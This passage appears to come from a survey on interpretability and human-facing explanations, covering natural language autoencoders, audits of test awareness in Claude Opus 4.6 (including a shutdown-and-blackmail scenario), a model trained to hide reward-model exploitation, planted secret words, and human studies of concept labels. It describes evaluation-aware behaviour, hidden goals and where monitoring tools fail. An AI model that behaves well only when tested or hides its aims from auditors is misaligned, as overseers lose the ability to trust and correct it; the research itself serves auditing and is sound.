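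The audit also looked for signs that the model treated a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test but may still be dangerous in use. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and in the transcript the researchers present, its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

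To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then flagged descriptions that referred to a test, and a transcript counted as "aware" if it had at least one flag. The flags matched two researchers' judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

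These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each token had an independent 0.6% chance of producing a flagged description, reading 10 tokens from each transcript would flag 6% of transcripts, reading 50 would flag 26%, and reading 500 would flag 95%. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, and say that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

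### Checking for a belief that nobody can observe

The researchers changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measure followed.

| Change | Effect on flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| real use instead of tests | generally fewer |
| adding a "being tested" direction to the activations | more, in all six evaluations |
| subtracting that direction | fewer, in all six evaluations |
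| rewriting test prompts to look like real requests | equal or fewer, in all eleven evaluations |

Several of the differences in the last row were within the range of chance.

The researchers computed the direction by comparing activations for two matched prompts, one of which states that the model is being tested. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because adding this direction changes the activation that the verbalizer reads, so the result shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction when someone puts it there. Subtracting the direction is more informative because, in three other tests from the audit, it also made the model itself write less often about being tested, which was measured without the verbalizer.

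Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that none of the checks shows that this state is a belief, because a state that encodes artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. For example, one rewritten prompt turns a chemistry question with four lettered answers into a message from someone who has just made a compound in the lab, which removes the exam format as well as the signs of a test. A homework question that a student pastes into a chat would be a useful comparison, since the request is real but looks like an exam.

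The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found awareness in fewer transcripts than the model expressed it in. Even when the model had just written that it suspected a test, the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention that suspicion. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a model has no suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, because the model could draw new conclusions from the whole transcript when asked and might not answer honestly. They speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to both problems, but acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well.

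Without ground truth, an audit can show that descriptions change with conditions and suggest where to look for other evidence, but it can't confirm the sentence "the model believes it is being tested".

The researchers also ran an audit where they already knew the answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. It had learned about these errors from invented research documents and had also learned to hide that it was exploiting them. An automated auditor had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

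This is real progress, though the tool still failed most of the time. The source of the information is also uncertain. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already encoded information from the invented documents, and it could have added some of that information when an activation merely suggested the topic. This would not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden motive, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained what the text described.

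### Editing a description to change behaviour

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test descriptions by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

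```
Δ     = R(edited text) − R(original text)
h_new = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖
```

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a direction for "mouse" could make the model write "mouse" without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this weakness. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit, although the edit contained no instruction to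 choose an odd number.

This is good evidence that the model uses the information about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. If so, the result doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain numbers.

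An edit also tests only the words it changes. The description of the rhyme included a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. The successful edit from rabbit to mouse doesn't support that phrase.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The invented jacket is an example of confabulation, a fluent statement that the activation doesn't support. A description can contain confabulation and still allow good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld explain why with a made-up description of a state, which lists words that the state responds to, such as "sorry", and adds that in this state the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, needn't change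 the score much. Any wording that moves the reconstructor's estimate towards h improves the score, whether or not the wording is true.

Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but that deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. For example, if a text is about Korean historical records, naming a Korean chronicle that it never mentions can still help the reconstructor. These tests covered only claims about the text that the target model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

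*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the two abilities separately on one released system. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closest to the real h was selected.

| Rival description | Right description wins |
|---|---|
| describes an activation from another conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
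| same description with one claim made false | 60.2% of 35 cases (guessing gives 50%) |

The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because descriptions of different conversations usually differ in topic. The other result has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 73%. Denamganaï also treats the verbalizer's own text as the true description. If that text already contains false claims, adding one more makes the comparison less clear-cut. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between identifying and describing, but it is too small to measure the gap between them.

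*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a larger audit with similar results, examined 1,517 specific claims by a released verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. It replaced each claim with a false alternative and measured the drop in reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions averaged 0.84, and only 2.1% of the substitutions lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

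The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time. The details may also be missing from the activation, since probes recovered specific facts only about one-third as well as they recovered the general topic. In that case, a verbalizer that has to write several passages will add plausible details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked how many of the details are right. A language model split each description into single claims and compared them with the source text. Another judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. For the four verbalizers that Anthropic released, the results were:

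| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

In one example, a text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is useful because it correctly conveys that the passage is about someone's real name, but it is mostly wrong because the names it contains are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

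The percentages measure agreement with the source text, so a correct statement about the model's expectations or plans could count as unsupported if the text doesn't contain it. The percentages also depend on an automated judge. Names that contradict the source text are still clear errors, and an auditor can't assume that claims about the model's reasoning are more reliable than claims about a text the model has just read.

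Descriptions contain more than the topic. Lek and colleagues also used pairs like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who had lent it. In their own training runs, the judge at first gave the right answer roughly 2 to 3 times as much probability when given the matching description as when given the description of the other text. After a few hundred training steps, the factor was roughly 3 to 11. A reader can therefore find specific information in a description even if the reconstruction score barely depends on it.

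The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording conveys information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs with small models and artificial texts. Most of the effect disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor processed the same wording. The larger systems have shown little sign of such codes so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and Denamganaï found a similarly small loss from rewording.

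### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn about much of this themselves. They treat descriptions as hypotheses, read them for themes and look for other evidence before relying on a finding. Their data support this approach, since claims about a text's general subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once.

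A theme repeated across neighbouring activations is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources, because the activations come from nearly the same text and one verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to write about evaluations, that theme will recur too. Comparing transcripts helps detect this, as when the researchers checked that languages other than the expected one hardly appeared.

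Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best in the cases where people need it least. An auditor can search training data for the cause of a sudden switch to Russian, but there may be no comparable check for a hidden goal in a released model. They propose separating the part of the output that identifies the activation from the part that explains its role, and marking each explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. An auditor could edit only the explanation, steer the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction, and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the explanation.

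### Training on more than the average activation

Other researchers have tried to reduce confabulation by addressing its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues reran the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

They trace part of the problem to how the objective treats uncertainty. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says only "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it is informative. But left and right average to zero, and for vectors of length 1 the lowest possible expected error is

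```
2 − 2·‖average of the remaining activations‖  =  2 − 2·0  =  2
```

This is the same error as with no description at all, so the verbalizer earns nothing for writing "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of h along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the real activation points right and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Given the word "horizontal", the reconstructor can now rule out up and choose right. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for narrowing the possibilities, even when their average stays the same.

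Compared with ordinary training on the same models, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful overall, with small losses on some tasks. Most claims are still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the ordinary one, doesn't require a claim to be true.

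### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one layer while the model trains, and penalises the model if they can't read chosen facts from its activations:

```
loss = error in predicting text + w · error of the classifiers
```

For Pythia 160M, a very small language model, the chosen facts were which of 64 words had recently appeared in the text. New probes could then detect these words reliably, and the model's ordinary predictions were barely worse. A newly trained verbalizer was correct on 44% of the words it named, compared with 6% for a model without this training.

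The probes were more accurate than the verbalizer, so an auditor could use them to check its text. In a test of this, an adversary replaced true words in descriptions with false ones chosen to harm the reconstruction score least, which removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false words. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true from false words with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

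This protection covers only facts chosen in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for other words. Further training must also keep the classifiers, because without them the facts became harder to read within a few hundred steps. Dingeto found that changing the activation at this point barely affected the model's behaviour, so RECAP can support a claim that the model encodes a fact, but not that it uses the fact.

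### Models with a planted secret word

Researchers can test a verbalizer more fairly by giving a model a secret that appears in neither the text nor the verbalizer's training. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used twelve altered versions of four open models. Each version produces hints about a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", but has been trained never to output the word itself. The verbalizers came from the original models, so nothing in their training indicated which secret word a version had.

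The secret word appeared in the descriptions for 14–27% of tokens. The researchers also compared versions on identical text that contained none of the three words. A version's own word appeared in its descriptions for 12–25% of tokens, and another version's word for no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same in each comparison, so the difference must have come from the activations. This is much stronger evidence for an encoding claim than a good reconstruction score.

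In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's on the same prompt and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so an auditor can run the test without having the audited model write anything.

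A difference between two activations is an unusual input for a verbalizer, so the researchers first tested it with word arithmetic:

```
h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)   →   does the description contain "queen"?
```

Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the expected word in 80–87% of cases when the researchers used the activation at the word itself. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. Simple association can't explain the result, because the combination still produced the expected word in 77–82% of the cases where the third word's activation alone never did.

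A secret word is easier to find than most things an auditor looks for. It is a common noun, the model was trained specifically to hint at it, and everyone agrees on the right answer. A hidden goal may take a whole sentence to describe, and people may disagree about which sentence is correct, as with the intention labels discussed earlier. The method did less well when Blasi Núñez and colleagues used it to look for models that misbehaved more broadly after training on harmful advice. It beat a method that used only the models' outputs, but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

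Compute is another limit, because the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for every token they describe. Torrielli and colleagues found that, on three of their four sets of transcripts, describing only 5% of the tokens, chosen by their place in the conversation, kept about 96% of the success rate of describing them all. Success meant finding at least one relevant description, so an auditor who wants to see whether a theme recurs would need to describe more tokens.

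### Reading an activation one word at a time

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, a simpler readout that ranks single words instead of writing sentences. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, explain how the lens works and extend it to models that process images and text.

The lens relies on the model's own last step, which compares the final activation with an output vector u for each word. An activation from an earlier layer isn't ready for this comparison, because later layers will still change it. The lens estimates their usual effect. For many texts, a program calculates how a small change in the earlier activation h would change the final one, and averages the results into a matrix J:

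```
J               = average of  ∂(final activation) / ∂h
score of word w = u_w · Norm( J·h )
```

Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its own output. If "bicycle" gets one of the highest scores, Huang and Wang count the concept as readable in that activation. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context, so a high score means activations like this one generally make the model more likely to produce the word.

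The same calculation gives each word a direction in activation space. If we ignore the rescaling, a word's score equals (Jᵀu_w)·h, so moving h along Jᵀu_w raises the score. Researchers can use these directions to swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known swap from 2025 that used features instead of this lens. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its "Texas" feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

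Huang and Wang used their version of the lens to intervene on concepts in image-and-text models. Their edits could redirect answers to multi-step reasoning questions, which is evidence that the models use these concepts as well as encode them. The effects were generally stronger when Huang and Wang represented a concept by a set of related words instead of its name alone. They found similar patterns in models of different sizes from several families. Concepts became readable early in training, but the models learned only later to make a concept more prominent when a question asked about it.

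Huang and Wang adapted the lens to work with images. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so they gave each type equal weight in the average. For activations from images, the same uninformative words tended to rank highest whatever the picture showed, so they subtracted the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens.

A ranked list of words leaves less room for invention than a paragraph because a fixed calculation produces it, not a language model. But some word always ranks first, even if the activation contains nothing that a single word can name. A list also doesn't show how the words relate. If "even", "odd" and "reward" all rank highly, an auditor still can't tell from the list which numbers the model predicts will earn the reward.

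## Studies with people: explanation, correction and trust

The experiments and audits so far compared labels with models or with the world. They do not show whether people who see the labels understand a system better, correct it successfully and know when not to rely on it.

### The argument for a symbolic interface

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems need symbols for dealing with people even if their own reasoning doesn't use any. One alternative is for people to learn to read a model's internal representations, but then people would have to adapt to the machine. Another is for people and machines to exchange raw data, such as images and recorded movements. This suits skills that are hard to put into words, but it is a slow way to convey anything else. Someone who wants the delivery vehicle never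 to stop on tram tracks could more easily say so in one sentence than compare many pairs of recordings and hope the vehicle learns what the preferred ones have in common.

Kambhampati and colleagues' design begins with a shared vocabulary, which has to come from people. Symbols that a system develops for efficiency, like the eight that Liu found in V-JEPA 2, may mean nothing to people. Each word then needs a grounding, usually a classifier trained on examples, that approximates how the user would apply the word. The researchers expect every grounding to be noisy, so the system should treat a label as uncertain evidence or check with the user.

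The vocabulary will also be incomplete. Suppose it contains "red light" but not "tram", and a passenger brakes for a tram near a red light. The system may infer that the passenger cares about red lights, because it has no label for trams. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system always keep some uncertainty about such inferences. When it detects a gap, it can highlight the relevant part of the image and prompt the person for a word. If people have no word for it either, the system may have to teach them the concept.

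Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, also want interfaces that give users explanations and accept their guidance. A system may do only one of these well. For example, people can give the Go program AlphaGo new rules, but it can't explain why a move is promising.

### Interfaces that don't mirror the computation

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, describes symbols as moving from the reasoning inside AI systems to the interface with people. On this view, early systems needed explicit reasoning because they could store only very simplified models of the world, and systems with richer learned models need less of it. People still need symbols because their memory and attention haven't grown. For example, self-driving cars might coordinate at an intersection without traffic lights, but a pedestrian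 crossing the road would still need one. Sun concludes that the symbols "need not mirror the internal computation".

This is plausible for a traffic light, which sets a rule that engineers can make cars obey. An explanation, however, is a claim about why the system did something, and it can be false. The vehicle that reports "red light" whenever it stops gives its passengers an explanation that is easy to understand but often wrong.

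By Sun's own standard, a useful explanation helps people understand, predict and trust a system's behaviour, even if it leaves out much of the computation. Prediction is a much harder test than trust, since people can trust a false explanation. A passenger who believes the "red light" explanation will expect the vehicle to move when the light turns green, even if a woman is still on the crossing. To help people predict behaviour, an explanation has to be right about what that behaviour depends on.

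Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, raise a similar concern about AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. They warn that fluent explanations can hide weak evidence, and that people can lose real oversight of an agent even when they share an understanding of the situation with it. Sun's essay and this commentary are both arguments without experiments.

### Explaining why a plan would fail

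Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an interface of the kind that Kambhampati and colleagues describe. The user asks why the system didn't follow some other plan. A program runs that plan in the system's own model of the task and finds the first action that fails. It then searches for a missing precondition, a fact that must hold for the action to work:

```
candidates = named concepts that are absent where the action failed

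repeat:  sample a nearby state where the same action works
         remove every candidate that is absent there too
```

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the character doesn't walk left. The program's explanation is that moving left requires no skull to be there. If the user's plan would work but at a higher total cost, the program gives a minimum cost for the step that raises it. If the program has ruled out every candidate explanation, it reports that the concept vocabulary is incomplete.

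A concept can also survive this search by chance, so Sreedharan and colleagues attach a confidence to each explanation. Let p be the probability, before sampling, that the concept is a precondition, and let q be the share of all states in which the concept is present. If the classifiers make no mistakes and the concept is present in all n sampled states where the action works, then

```
confidence = p / ( p + (1 − p)·qⁿ )
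```

Suppose the delivery vehicle can drive off in ten sampled states, and the road is clear and the doors are closed in all ten. Take p = 0.5 for both concepts. If the road is clear in half of all states, the confidence that "road clear" is a precondition is 0.999. If the doors are closed in 90% of all states, the confidence for "doors closed" is only 0.74, because the doors could easily be closed in all ten states even if driving off didn't require it. The lowest confidence in the experiments, 0.51, was also for a very common concept, although the program had correctly ruled out all the others. The full method also allows for classifier errors.

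The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as anywhere else. If the vehicle can't leave while the depot is shut, and the vocabulary includes "daylight" but not "depot open", "daylight" could get a high confidence. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias. The confidence is about why a plan fails in the system's model of the task, so it doesn't show which concepts a network used to choose its own plan.

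Two groups of 20 graduate students evaluated the explanations. In the first group, 19 found an explanation that named the missing precondition more useful than a plain statement of which action failed. In the second, 16 preferred an explanation of costs that used concepts to a list of the cost of each step. If students had chosen at random, 16 or more would have preferred the concepts less than 1% of the time. But the groups rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

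Another experiment tested whether the explanations helped. The students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After an illegal push, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group read the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted areas of the screen, including the switch.

| Explanation | Students | Average time | Average steps |
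|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that a correct label can teach people a rule faster than a highlighted picture, though the label practically gave away the solution. Sreedharan and colleagues also left out 12 of the original 60 students because they hadn't reported looking at the explanation. Every label was correct, so the experiment couldn't show what people do with a wrong one.

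### Clinicians who correct concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies of concept explanations, which have had mixed results. It lists one study in which people favoured concept explanations and three in which they didn't. In a study of a document recommender, people edited the concepts in their own profiles, and the recommender's accuracy rose by 20–47%. In another study, people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could point the model to parts of an image were right 72.7% of the time, against 73.6% for those who couldn't, and people often agreed with the model whether or not it was right. The recommender's users may have had an advantage because they knew their own interests better than a model could.

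Furby and colleagues studied people working with concept bottleneck models. In the experiments without people, the corrected values came from the data set, but a user has to judge which values are wrong.

Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs each. Every photograph showed either malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model provided its diagnosis as a second opinion, along with values for 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians could change any value with a slider and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. One of two groups also had saliency maps. The model was right on 88% of its test images, but on only 70% of the images in the study.

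Seven clinicians used the sliders to make 93 changes. The concept values mostly stayed as accurate or became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Only 14 changes altered the diagnosis. Clinicians who used the sliders had an accuracy of 78.6% in their own answers, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Every clinician had the model's help, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse alone.

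Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than a clinician would. About half of the changes also looked like experiments rather than corrections. Leakage could have the same effect, because it can make even a correct change worsen the prediction.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians gave the same diagnosis as the model for 82% of the images on which they left the sliders alone. When they moved a slider, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis for 66% of the images. The researchers conclude that the sliders helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy of 70%, and that those who didn't use them trusted it too much. But the clinicians chose when to use the sliders, and someone who doubts a diagnosis has more reason to try them. Doubt could therefore explain both the slider use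 and the lower agreement.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement with the model rose from 66% to 78% after slider changes. The 78% includes matches with any diagnosis the model showed along the way. There were only two possible diagnoses, so once the sliders had produced both, any answer counted as agreement. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 66%.

### Card players with a weakened model

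In a larger study, Furby and colleagues deliberately gave some people a worse model. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, with a model suggesting moves in all but the first. Its concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, described the cards. The better model suggested the best move in 98.9% of test cases. The researchers trained the worse one on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, so it misread some of the cards in the study and suggested the best move in 81.3% of cases.

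They divided the players into eight groups, which differed in the model and in what they saw on the screen. The table shows how often players made the best move, with slider users listed separately:

| On the screen | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders added, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders added, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
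| Sliders and saliency maps added, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps added, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw the concepts did significantly better than those who saw only the suggested move. Using the sliders brought no significant further gain. The large difference for the weakened model (84.3% against 75.7%) is hard to interpret because players again chose whether to use the sliders, and only 23 of the 52 who had them did.

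Furby and colleagues warn that sliders can lead to over-trust, because slider use was associated with more agreement with the model but not reliably with better play. But players may also have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted. The table also suggests too little trust in the accurate model. Even the best group was about eight points less accurate than that model, so these players would have done better by copying it.

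The two models' accuracy differed by almost 18 points, but players' reliance on them seems to have differed much less. Players agreed with the accurate model in 80% of cases and with the weakened one in 75%. Even that difference may not mean that players noticed the weakness, because a good player who ignored both models would still agree more often with the accurate one.

The slider changes are better evidence that some players noticed wrong labels. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the player moved a slider once and set it close to 0 or 1. Of 83 such changes, 72 were on the weakened model. As the games went on, players made fewer changes to concepts that were already right, but when concepts were wrong they kept making about two changes at a time. These counts don't show how many wrong labels people missed. Blackjack is also an easy case, since players can compare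 each label with the cards in front of them. A passenger could check "pedestrian" by looking out of the window, but couldn't check "goal conflict" that way.

Asking people to rate explanations may be even less informative. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, players who saw the accurate model's concepts rated the explanations at 0.78, while players who had the same model but saw no concepts rated them at 0.74.

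### Chess concepts without names

Kambhampati and colleagues foresaw that a system might have to teach people new concepts, and researchers could try this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

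AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations z along its preferred continuation with those along worse ones. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

```
v · z(preferred, move t)  >  v · z(rejected, move t)     for every move t
```

Such a direction represents something the plan increases, and reversing the inequality finds something the plan avoids. Neither search requires a human label.

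The researchers tested whether each direction was useful for teaching by finding other positions that satisfied the same inequality and using them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these weren't specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to grandmasters' games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

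Four of the world's top grandmasters then took part in three phases. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each test normally had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
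|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32.

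The cause of the gain is less clear. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions, which improved much less. The grandmasters had no such comparison group. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the later ones could still have been easier. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept.

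One concept would be hard to name. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares White to push a pawn close to its own king. The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the four new ones.

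Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what these puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, but say this may not capture it fully. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the known concepts most strongly related to this one were "space" and "recapture". An engineer limited to existing names might have called it "space", which would be much too broad.

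The earlier version also describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but rejected its move in a later puzzle for the same concept because Black could try to keep its extra material. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they learned.

The study is modest evidence that useful concepts can lack a name and that people can learn some of them from examples. But the participants were among the best players in the world, studying a game they knew extremely well. A passenger without comparable expertise is unlikely to learn a traffic concept from four videos.

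### Shared labels for goals

Teams use labels to coordinate their work as well as to understand a system. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record of goals for people who do office work with AI. An AI system usually receives a request without the reason behind it, though the reason can affect what the response should be. For example, a summary of a report for a meeting should differ from one for a new colleague.

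Each goal in the record answers up to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links it to a broader goal and "how" to smaller ones. For the delivery vehicle, part of the record might be:

```
keep the customer
   ↑ why
deliver the parcel     who: vehicle 3     who else: dispatcher     when: by noon
   ↓ how
park in the bay        where: Mill Street
```

If the bay is blocked, the dispatcher can see that parking there is only a means to an end and suggest handing over the parcel at the corner. The record can also show that one goal conflicts with another. The label "goal conflict" would then refer to goals people can read and dispute, so it would be easier to check than a probe's reading of z. But the label would describe only the recorded goals, and the vehicle might pursue others. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that representing a goal doesn't ensure that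 a system acts on it, and they cite research in which AI agents drifted from their original goals.

The proposed record would distinguish goals that a person has stated or approved from goals that a system has inferred. Inference relies mostly on past behaviour, but a goal concerns what a person wants next. People's own statements are also incomplete. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, who found that people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. The system would therefore suggest goals for people to revise. This takes time, and managers could also use the record to monitor their staff more closely.

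Molinaro and colleagues cite tests of some parts of the layer but don't test the layer itself. Chi and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by AI, even when the AI's goals were just as relevant and better formulated. Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined the results of many experiments and found that monitoring progress helps people reach their goals. These results support letting people write the goals and track progress toward them, but they don't show that sharing a record reduces mistakes in a team of people and AI systems.

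Lou and colleagues point out that research on teams assumes members who share an understanding of a situation will notice when events contradict it and correct it together. But an AI agent may revise its plans and even its objectives as it works, so an agreement can go out of date without anyone noticing. They suggest that repeated updates could make the misunderstanding worse. For example, a dispatcher who sees "deliver by noon" on the screen all morning may stop checking what the vehicle is doing. Researchers could test for this by having an agent change a goal partway through a task without updating the on-screen record, and measuring how long teams with and without the record take to notice.
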